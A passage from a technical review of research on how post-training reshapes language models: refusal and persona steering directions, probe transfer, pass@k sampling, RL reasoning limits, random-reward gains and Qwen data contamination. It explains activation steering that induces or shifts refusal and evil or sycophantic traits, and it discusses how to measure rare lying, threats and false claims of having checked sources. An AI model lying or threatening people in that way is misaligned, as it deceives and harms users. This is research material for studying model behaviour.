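r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

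They compare two directions u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far higher than random directions would give.

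Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a direction found in either the base model or the post-trained model can be tried in the other. In probe transfer, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on one model's activations and test it on the other's. In steering transfer, they take a direction found in one model, add it to the other's activations while it generates text, and measure how its behavior changes.

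The four researchers used steering transfer, adding the chat models' directions to the base models' activations. The base models then refused over 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. The base models' own directions had a similar effect. Further tests suggested that the base versions of Qwen and Gemma already relied on the same direction as their chat versions when they refused, and that base LLaMA 1 did not. The researchers concluded that chat tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma and might have added a different one in LLaMA 1.

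Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token. They calculated the cosine between each activation and the corresponding chat model's refusal direction. The cosine was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training uses it for refusal.

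### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built on both studies in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and found a much larger difference between base and post-trained models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version, and a version that Ai2 had tuned with SFT on its Tülu 3 data.

For comparison, they also looked for a truthfulness direction, using simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States". Every prompt included four worked examples. Probes trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probes did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. The base model's direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

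The refusal directions were less similar. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with those of both post-trained models. These are the shares of harmless requests that each model refused when the team added a direction:

| Model | No direction added | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Meta's Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

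Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This fits Meta's Instruct model, but the base direction had a strong effect on the Tülu model. The Tülu model's direction also made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, although different organizations tuned the two models. Their post-training may have created similar directions independently, or strengthened the same small part of what the base model already had.

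The comparison with truthfulness is also uneven. The worked examples made the true-or-false task clear to the base model, but a base model does not necessarily refuse harmful requests, and in this experiment it refused only 21% of them. The length of the direction also matters, because Du and colleagues added each refusal direction at its original length, and a shorter direction shifts the model's activations less. However, the base direction was long enough to affect the Tülu model, so length alone is unlikely to explain why it had so little effect on the Instruct model.

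### How both refusal results can be true

Arditi and colleagues asked whether the base model's activations differ along the chat model's direction, while Du and colleagues asked whether the two models' own directions are the same. The base model's activations can differ along the chat model's direction even if its own direction is different.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and the base model's average activation is (1, 2) for harmful prompts and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The harmful average has a cosine of 0.45 with the chat direction and the harmless average has a cosine of 0, so the chat direction separates the two sets. But the base model's own direction, the difference between its two averages, is (1, 2) − (0, −3) = (1, 5), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the chat direction. The base model distinguishes the prompts mainly along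 the second dimension, which the chat direction doesn't capture.

This would reconcile the two measurements, but it doesn't explain why the steering results differ. The four researchers mainly moved directions from chat models to base models, whereas Du and colleagues' table shows transfer from base models to chat models. A chat model's direction could trigger refusals in both models even if the base model's direction consists mostly of something else.

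### Harmfulness or refusal

The direction could encode the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse it, or both. The two sets of prompts differ in whether the request is harmful, and if the assistant refuses nearly all harmful requests and no harmless ones, harmfulness and refusal almost always occur together. The direction could also encode incidental differences in wording between the two sets.

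A simple model shows how the mixture might change with post-training. Suppose that a harmful prompt adds a vector H to the activations, that being about to refuse adds a vector R, and that nothing else differs between the two sets. The difference of means is then

r = H + (p₁ − p₀) · R

where p₁ and p₀ are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. With the rates that Du and colleagues measured, the Instruct model's direction would be H + 0.98R and the base model's would be H + 0.20R. If H and R are about equally long, the base model's "refusal direction" would mostly encode harmfulness.

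However, this can't fully explain the low cosine. If H and R are at right angles and the same in both models, the cosine is at least 0.75, whatever the lengths of H and R. For it to be very low, H or R must have changed, or the measurements must differ in some other way. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so the base and Instruct directions may come from different places in the network.

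Steering doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal either, because adding H to a harmless request might make the model treat it as harmful and refuse it for that reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent the two separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each set of test prompts and treats steering effects as evidence that a direction is relevant, but not that it causes refusal in normal use.

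Base models allow a better test because they refuse only some harmful requests. Experimenters could compare the activations for refused and answered requests within the harmful set, which would hold harmfulness roughly constant. They could then check whether the resulting direction predicts which requests the post-trained model refuses. The same comparison is hard with an assistant that refuses 98% of harmful requests, because it answers so few.

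### Persona directions during pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used directions to study when a trait first becomes available to a model. They extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior from 17 checkpoints of the Olmo 3 7B base model. Each prompt described a character called Alex, for example as someone who wants to cause harm or as someone who wants to help, and then began a sentence for the model to complete, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". A language model judged the continuations, and they kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They computed each direction as the difference between the average activations for the two descriptions.

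Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training (about 13 billion tokens) for every trait except humor, which was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the representations of these traits and that post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Steering with the evil and sycophantic directions became less effective during DPO, not during SFT.

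The early directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions. In a separate test, the team extracted the evil direction from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three directions had cosines below 0.5 with each other, but each could steer the model in all three formats, with one of the nine effects not statistically reliable. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that two directions have different effects, which is another reason not to rely on the cosine alone for refusal.

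To check that the effects were specific, the team also steered base checkpoints with random directions and with directions calculated from continuations with shuffled labels. The real directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large. The shuffled labels are the stricter control because the random directions were ordinary Gaussian noise, most of which falls in parts of the space that the model hardly uses. Both controls test steering only within base checkpoints, so the transfer to the Instruct model needs separate controls.

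One such control would be a direction from an unrelated model with vectors of the same size. Since separately trained models don't share coordinates, this direction should have little effect unless researchers first learn a mapping between the two models. If the mapped direction then worked as well as one from the Instruct model's own base, its success would reflect something many language models learn, and the base direction's success would no longer be evidence that the assistant inherited the trait from that particular base.

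The results also varied between model families. In Apertus-8B, another open model, evil directions from the first 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the Instruct version. In Olmo 3, adding the evil direction to the final base model raised the average evil score by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, from below 2. Even a working direction shows only that the trait is available in the model, and doesn't explain why an assistant would behave badly without steering.

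### Information that the answers don't use

A property can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. He scored their answers with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two groups. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the judge tends to order the groups the wrong way round.

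Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. On identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' d′ by an average of 0.34 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons.

A classifier based only on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on chat messages, better than the typical probe. A successful probe may therefore detect vocabulary in the input rather than a judgment about authorship that the model has made but doesn't report. When Laubrock trained the probes on newspaper segments and applied them to chat messages, they tended to order the messages the wrong way round, so a direction that transfers between two models does not necessarily represent authorship in general.

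How well a probe transfers between base and post-trained models also depends on where in the prompt researchers read the activations. Probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the tokens of the text itself, but the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token, where the answer forms, in the upper third of the network. Many of the probes for the longer texts already had the maximum score, so small changes at those positions could have gone unnoticed.

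To find out which activations mattered for the answers, Laubrock copied activations between the base and SFT versions of Apertus. Both versions read the same textbook summary and question. At layer 16 of 32, he replaced one version's activations with the other's, either at the tokens of the summary or at the tokens after it, and let the model finish. These are the resulting d′ values:

| Model giving the answer | Nothing replaced | Summary tokens replaced | Later tokens replaced |
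|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the SFT model's activations on the summary with the base model's had little effect, but replacing those after the summary raised its performance almost to the base model's level. The reverse exchange made the base model perform well below the SFT model, so mixing the two models' activations can itself affect performance. In lower layers of Apertus, the summary's activations accounted for part of the difference. Post-training therefore mainly changed how the model used the text to answer.

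Post-training can also improve how well models use information they already represent. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes were nearly perfect in every model, but several base models answered poorly, while their post-trained versions answered much better.

The strongest evidence about the source of such changes comes from an experiment in which Laubrock tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of who had written a news article. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but made it order the chat messages the wrong way round. Because the base model and the other conversations were the same, the difference must come from the added data. A similar experiment on refusal would tune one base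 model on two sets of conversations that differ only in whether they include refusals, then measure the refusal rates and the directions.

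## Sampling a base model many times

A base model may have an ability that it rarely shows. Experimenters can look for it by giving the model the same problem many times and checking whether any answer is correct. Researchers have mainly used this design to investigate whether RL gives models new reasoning ability or makes them use their existing ability more reliably.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Experimenters don't know p, so they sample n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones and compute

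pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct and k is 4. Of the 70 possible choices, 15 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed rate of 2/8 into the simpler formula gives 68%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

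### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL in which a program checks the final answer. For math, they used Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other teams had trained with RL directly from the base model. They sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six tests, and gave each base model and its RL-trained version the same prompt, without worked examples. They also tested programming problems and math problems with images, but the starting models for those had already received some post-training, so those comparisons measure only the effect of RL.

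The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

To see how such a crossing can arise, suppose a base model can solve 80% of the problems in a test, each with a probability of 0.05 per attempt. After RL, the model can solve only 60% of them, but each with a probability of 0.9 per attempt.

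| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The curves can cross only if RL lowered the model's success rate on some problems. RL may still have made other problems newly solvable, so experimenters need to compare individual problems too. Yue and colleagues did this for AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of programming problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model had not.

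The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using the RL method GRPO, and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the percentages solved:

| GRPO steps | Similar problems, k = 1 | Similar problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
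| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the similar problems, the model's single-attempt score nearly tripled, while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. However, the base model did not always overtake the RL-trained models. In the team's comparison of six RL algorithms, all six still had a slight lead over the base model on MATH500 at k = 256.

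GRPO's use of groups of replies helps explain the narrowing. This experiment used eight replies per problem, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time yields at least one correct reply in 34% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups contain a correct reply, and the rest contribute nothing to the update. Training on easier problems still changes the weights, and it can make the rare solutions rarer. Lower diversity partly explains the narrowing too, but when Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's, it still scored lower than the base model at large k.

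"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RL, as currently practiced, doesn't take a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. The method can detect such an expansion, since a Qwen model that DeepSeek had tuned on reasoning written by its stronger model R1 scored above its base model at every number of samples tested.

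### What counts as within reach

A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every string. Any solution is "within the base model's distribution" in this sense, so the claim means little without a threshold. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Their threshold is practical, because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

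A fixed number of attempts doesn't sharply separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't. With 256 attempts, a model has a 92% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate is 1%, and a 23% chance if the rate is 0.1%. A fall from 1% to 0.1% would therefore often look like a lost ability, although the model can still solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the RL model's solutions, using 16 solutions to each of two AIME24 problems. The base model predicted them about as well as the most predictable of its own solutions. But this measure is an average over tokens, computed while the base model reads an existing solution, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison of token ranks. If every token in a 500-token solution had a probability of 90%, the solution would look highly predictable, but the chance of sampling exactly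 that text would be about 1 in 10²³. Whether the base model can reach a correct answer depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, which only sampling estimates directly.

Guessing can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time, so pass@k is nearly useless for multiple choice. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME24 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the pass@k curves kept a similar shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME24, leaving out one ambiguous case. A program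 that must pass a set of tests is much harder to guess, and the results on coding problems were similar.

If no sampled answer is correct, the model may still be able to solve the problem at a low rate. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no successes, the limit is about 1.2% after 256 attempts and 0.3% after 1,024.

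### Better answers without training

If RL mainly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which makes already probable answers much more probable. The method aims to choose each complete answer with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is 4 in the reasoning tests.

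Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time, whereas power sampling weights whole answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is more likely. The corresponding temperature of 0.5 squares each opening's total probability, giving 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second is more likely even though each of its answers is less probable than the first opening's answer.

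Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the method by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. The base model first writes 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. The algorithm never checks whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

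These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in a single attempt:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| After RL on math problems | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 86% of the gain from RL, and low temperature alone achieved 54%, so decoding settings matter as much as they did with URIAL. Power sampling beat RL on programming, but this RL model had trained only on math. With the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling also outperformed RL on MATH500 at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k.

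Power sampling adds no training data and no reward, so the ability behind its correct answers must come from the base model. Karan and Du chose α by experiment, but accuracy changed little above α = 2, so tuning it added very little information. The result doesn't prove that RL works by the same sharpening, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. On GPQA, power sampling also recovered only about half of RL's gain.

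### When RL keeps its lead

Other researchers argue that RL can extend a model's reach under the right conditions. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that training passes through two stages. At each step, the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so a rare token's score hardly changes even if the token leads to the best answer. In the first stage, RL therefore reinforces good tokens that the model already samples often, and the model's reach may shrink. In the second stage, those tokens approach a probability of 1 and their scores grow more slowly. If the model then occasionally samples the better token, RL can raise that token's probability and lower that of the previously dominant token, and the model's reach may expand.

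On this account, the falling scores at k = 256 in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run could belong to the first stage, and longer training might reverse the decline. The account doesn't predict when the second stage begins, which makes it harder to test. It also counts raising the probability of a correct answer above 1/k as an expansion. For k = 256 this threshold is 0.4%, so a model that already gives a correct answer sometimes can "expand" by giving it more often.

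Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model that can search a small collection of texts before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, and tuned another copy with SFT on worked solutions to the same questions. The test included 100 questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. These are the percentages solved with up to five searches per attempt:

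| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| After RL | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |
| After SFT | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73 |

Here the RL model starts behind, then takes a lead that grows with k, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. When the two searches were independent, the RL model's lead instead shrank from 9 points at k = 1 to 4 points at k = 64.

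The final gap in the table is small. The RL model solved five questions that the original model had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. If each of these six differences were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 math problems, which the RL training didn't include, the model gained three and lost three, so some changes of this kind are clearly noise. Zhai and colleagues describe the five questions as beyond the original model at any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The contrast with SFT is firmer, since the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

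They also found that RL shifted the model toward search strategies it already used, without adding many new ones. Yue and colleagues describe RL similarly, so the two groups disagree less about the mechanism than about whether to call the result an expansion. RL also didn't make this model's searches less varied. After RL, the model produced an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 before training and 14.7 after SFT. This variety may be why its curve didn't flatten early.

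In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, mostly to such problems, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three math tests, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

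The teacher's solutions add information from outside the model, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can extend a model's reach. A version with the same solutions but no RL would help separate the two contributions. Ordinary RL had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's average pass@256 by 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 15, so the results contradict any general claim that RL expands or shrinks a model's reach.

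The experiments differ in their starting models, whether a teacher contributed solutions, whether the model could gather information between steps, and how well they measure the starting model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of problems in one attempt in Cai and colleagues' test, 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' and 49.8% in Karan and Du's. With 256 attempts, the first two groups obtained 94.1% and 96.2%. Different prompts and settings probably account for most of the variation with one attempt, but they matter much less with many attempts. Sampling more does not help if the pretraining data contained the test problems, which is a particular concern for Qwen models.

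### Estimating rare conduct

The same design can measure how often a base model lies, threatens the user or claims to have done something it hasn't. For these behaviors, the rate per reply is more informative than pass@k. If a base model threatens users in 0.1% of its replies, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one threat, but that figure is a poor guide to how the model usually behaves.

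To estimate how often a base model shows a behavior, experimenters can sample many replies to each of a fixed set of matched prompts and count the replies that show it. The sampling settings should preserve rare replies. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least probable tokens at each step, which suits math but could eliminate a behavior that starts with an unlikely word. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without this cutoff draws replies according to the base model's own probabilities. Using many prompts also matters, because an average rate of 0.1% could mean that the behavior is equally rare on every prompt, or that one prompt in a hundred triggers it 10% of the time.

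Judging errors matter more when the behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies contain a threat, and the judge finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag about 60 replies, about 50 of which contain no threat, so someone should read every flagged reply. If no replies contain a threat, the 3/n rule applies, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies. This limit holds only for the prompts and settings in the experiment.

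Whether a behavior counts as "latent" in the base model depends on a threshold, which experimenters should choose before sampling and state as a rate under a given prompt. Finding the behavior in 1% of replies to an ordinary question supports a much stronger claim than finding it once in 100,000 replies to a leading question.

Even an accurate measurement of a rare behavior in a base model doesn't explain why the behavior became common after training. Suppose a base model falsely claims to have checked a source in 0.1% of replies and admits that it can't open sources in another 0.1%. After training, the assistant makes the false claim in 30% of replies. Both behaviors were equally common in the base model, so their presence there can't explain why only the false claim became frequent. RL could reinforce the false claim because the base model sometimes produced it, but a reward that favored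 honest replies could have made the admission common instead. With SFT, the behavior doesn't have to appear in the base model's samples, because the training examples can introduce it.

Sharpening is a possible exception. Suppose 5% of a base model's replies are the same refusal, and the other 95% are 950 different answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. Power sampling with α = 4 would produce the refusal more than 99.9% of the time, even though the model was never rewarded for refusing. Post-training that sharpened the base model's distribution in this way could also turn a minority behavior into the usual one. Experimenters could test for this by applying power sampling to the base model and comparing the behavior's rate with its rate in the assistant. If the rate stayed low under power sampling, sharpening alone would probably not explain the assistant's behavior.

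## Contaminated data and weak baselines in the Qwen results

Many experiments on RL for reasoning start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In 2025, several teams found that these models improved at math even when the reward had little or no connection to the right answer. This result seems to show that RL mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. But Qwen's pretraining data probably contained some of the test problems, and many of the scores researchers reported for the models before RL were too low.

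### Rewards without information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math, with GRPO. They made five versions that differed in how a reply earned a reward of 1 instead of 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. These are the gains after 300 steps, in percentage points:

| Reward | A reply earns 1 if | Gain |
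|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in an answer box, as the prompt requests | +13.8 |

A coin flip gives no information about which answers are right, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

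OLMo-2 improved clearly only with correct rewards, and random and incorrect rewards left the Llama models about where they started or made them worse. Since the RL was the same, the difference from Qwen must come from the starting models, and Shao and colleagues attribute it at least partly to pretraining.

Random rewards are therefore a useful control. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, and subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points for the information about correctness. Without this control, an experimenter would credit the whole gain to that information. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for future RL studies. However, the training prompts also carry information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether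 a math instruction accompanied the tokens.

Coin-flip rewards can change a model's accuracy because GRPO's clipping rule, which keeps each update small, tends to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out over many replies, since a reply is as likely to get a positive weight as a negative one. Suppose the rule's limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. The rule blocks further increases above the upper limit and further decreases below the lower one, but still allows changes back toward the old probability. A token that starts at 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, which keep it roughly in place. A token that starts at 85% has limits at 68% and 102%. No probability can reach 102%, so only the lower limit matters, and on average the token's probability rises.

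Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO came to favor whichever action was already more likely, while REINFORCE, a more basic RL method, did not. Shao and colleagues at first did not settle on a mechanism. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

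"Spurious Rewards" suggests that clipping amplifies habits such as "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python as part of its solution but can't run it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's replies did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random or incorrect rewards, about 90% or more of replies contained code. This increase can explain only part of the improvement. If every reply contained code and 60.9% were still right, the score would rise by 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

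### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two reasons why random rewards might help Qwen but not Llama. Qwen could be better at math, or its pretraining data could have included the test problems. To check for this contamination, they gave each model the beginning of a problem and had it write the rest. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about powers of 2, and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

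These are the shares of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Some endings are easy to guess, so the newer tests are an important control. With 80% of the text in the prompt, each of the three models completed 4% or 5% of the LiveMathBench problems exactly. Guessing can't explain a rate of 54.6% from a shorter prompt, so Qwen's pretraining data very probably contained many MATH-500 problems.

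To test whether this caused the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that no model had seen the problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, using five-step problems in one experiment and ten-step problems in another. Exact answers were too rare for a reward of 0 or 1, so the correct reward measured how close each answer came. The model improved steadily with this reward and eventually did better than the best of 16 samples from the base model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and a reward that favored wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

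Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, is the main reason random rewards help Qwen. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. On the ten-step problems, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of about 50%, and clipping has little effect on such tokens. Random rewards might therefore fail to help on any problem where the model is unsure, even one in its pretraining data. A better control would use new problems that match MATH-500 in style and in how confidently the model answers them.

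AIME 2025 comes closer to such a control. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewards other than the correct one changed AIME 2025 scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, whereas format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10 points on AIME 2024. This fits the contamination explanation, although each test has only 30 problems.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, argues that its training data was not contaminated because the datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses the training problems, but a model could still have memorized the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, describes a third explanation, in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit from random rewards. The review considers the question open because the studies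 used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations. Clipping could explain how random rewards make likely tokens even more likely, and memorized solutions could be one reason Qwen's likely tokens so often lead to the right answer.

### How a low baseline becomes a training gain

Part of the gain may have been available without any training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the Qwen2.5-Math base models with different prompts. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems solved:

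| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Question only | 61.8 | 69.0 |

For the 7B model, changing the prompt moved the score by 69 points, more than twice as much as any reward did. The Qwen models did best with no template, whereas Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more readily with one. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included data from chat models, and Liu and colleagues suspect it contained questions joined directly to their answers.

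Liu and colleagues then ran RL on the 1.5B model with each of the three prompts that had no worked examples. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% over five math tests with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's template and 33.1% with the question alone. With suitable training problems, all three versions reached about 40%, so the gains were about 32, 16 and 7 points. They conclude that an unsuitable template destroys an ability that RL then rebuilds.

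Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the papers reported scores before RL training that were well below those from Qwen's developers or from standardized evaluations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, their comparison score was 64.3%, taken from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated many models under common conditions. Two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%.

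The choice of baseline changes the apparent gain considerably. The last two columns below compare Shao and colleagues' trained models with this score and with Liu and colleagues' best score for the base model:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% (reported) | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.5 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.5 |
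| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

Measured against the highest baseline, the random reward's gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 2 points for 500 problems. Correct rewards still produce a larger gain than random ones.

Let S(before, c) and S(after, c) be a model's scores before and after training under evaluation settings c, and let c* be settings that suit the base model better. Then

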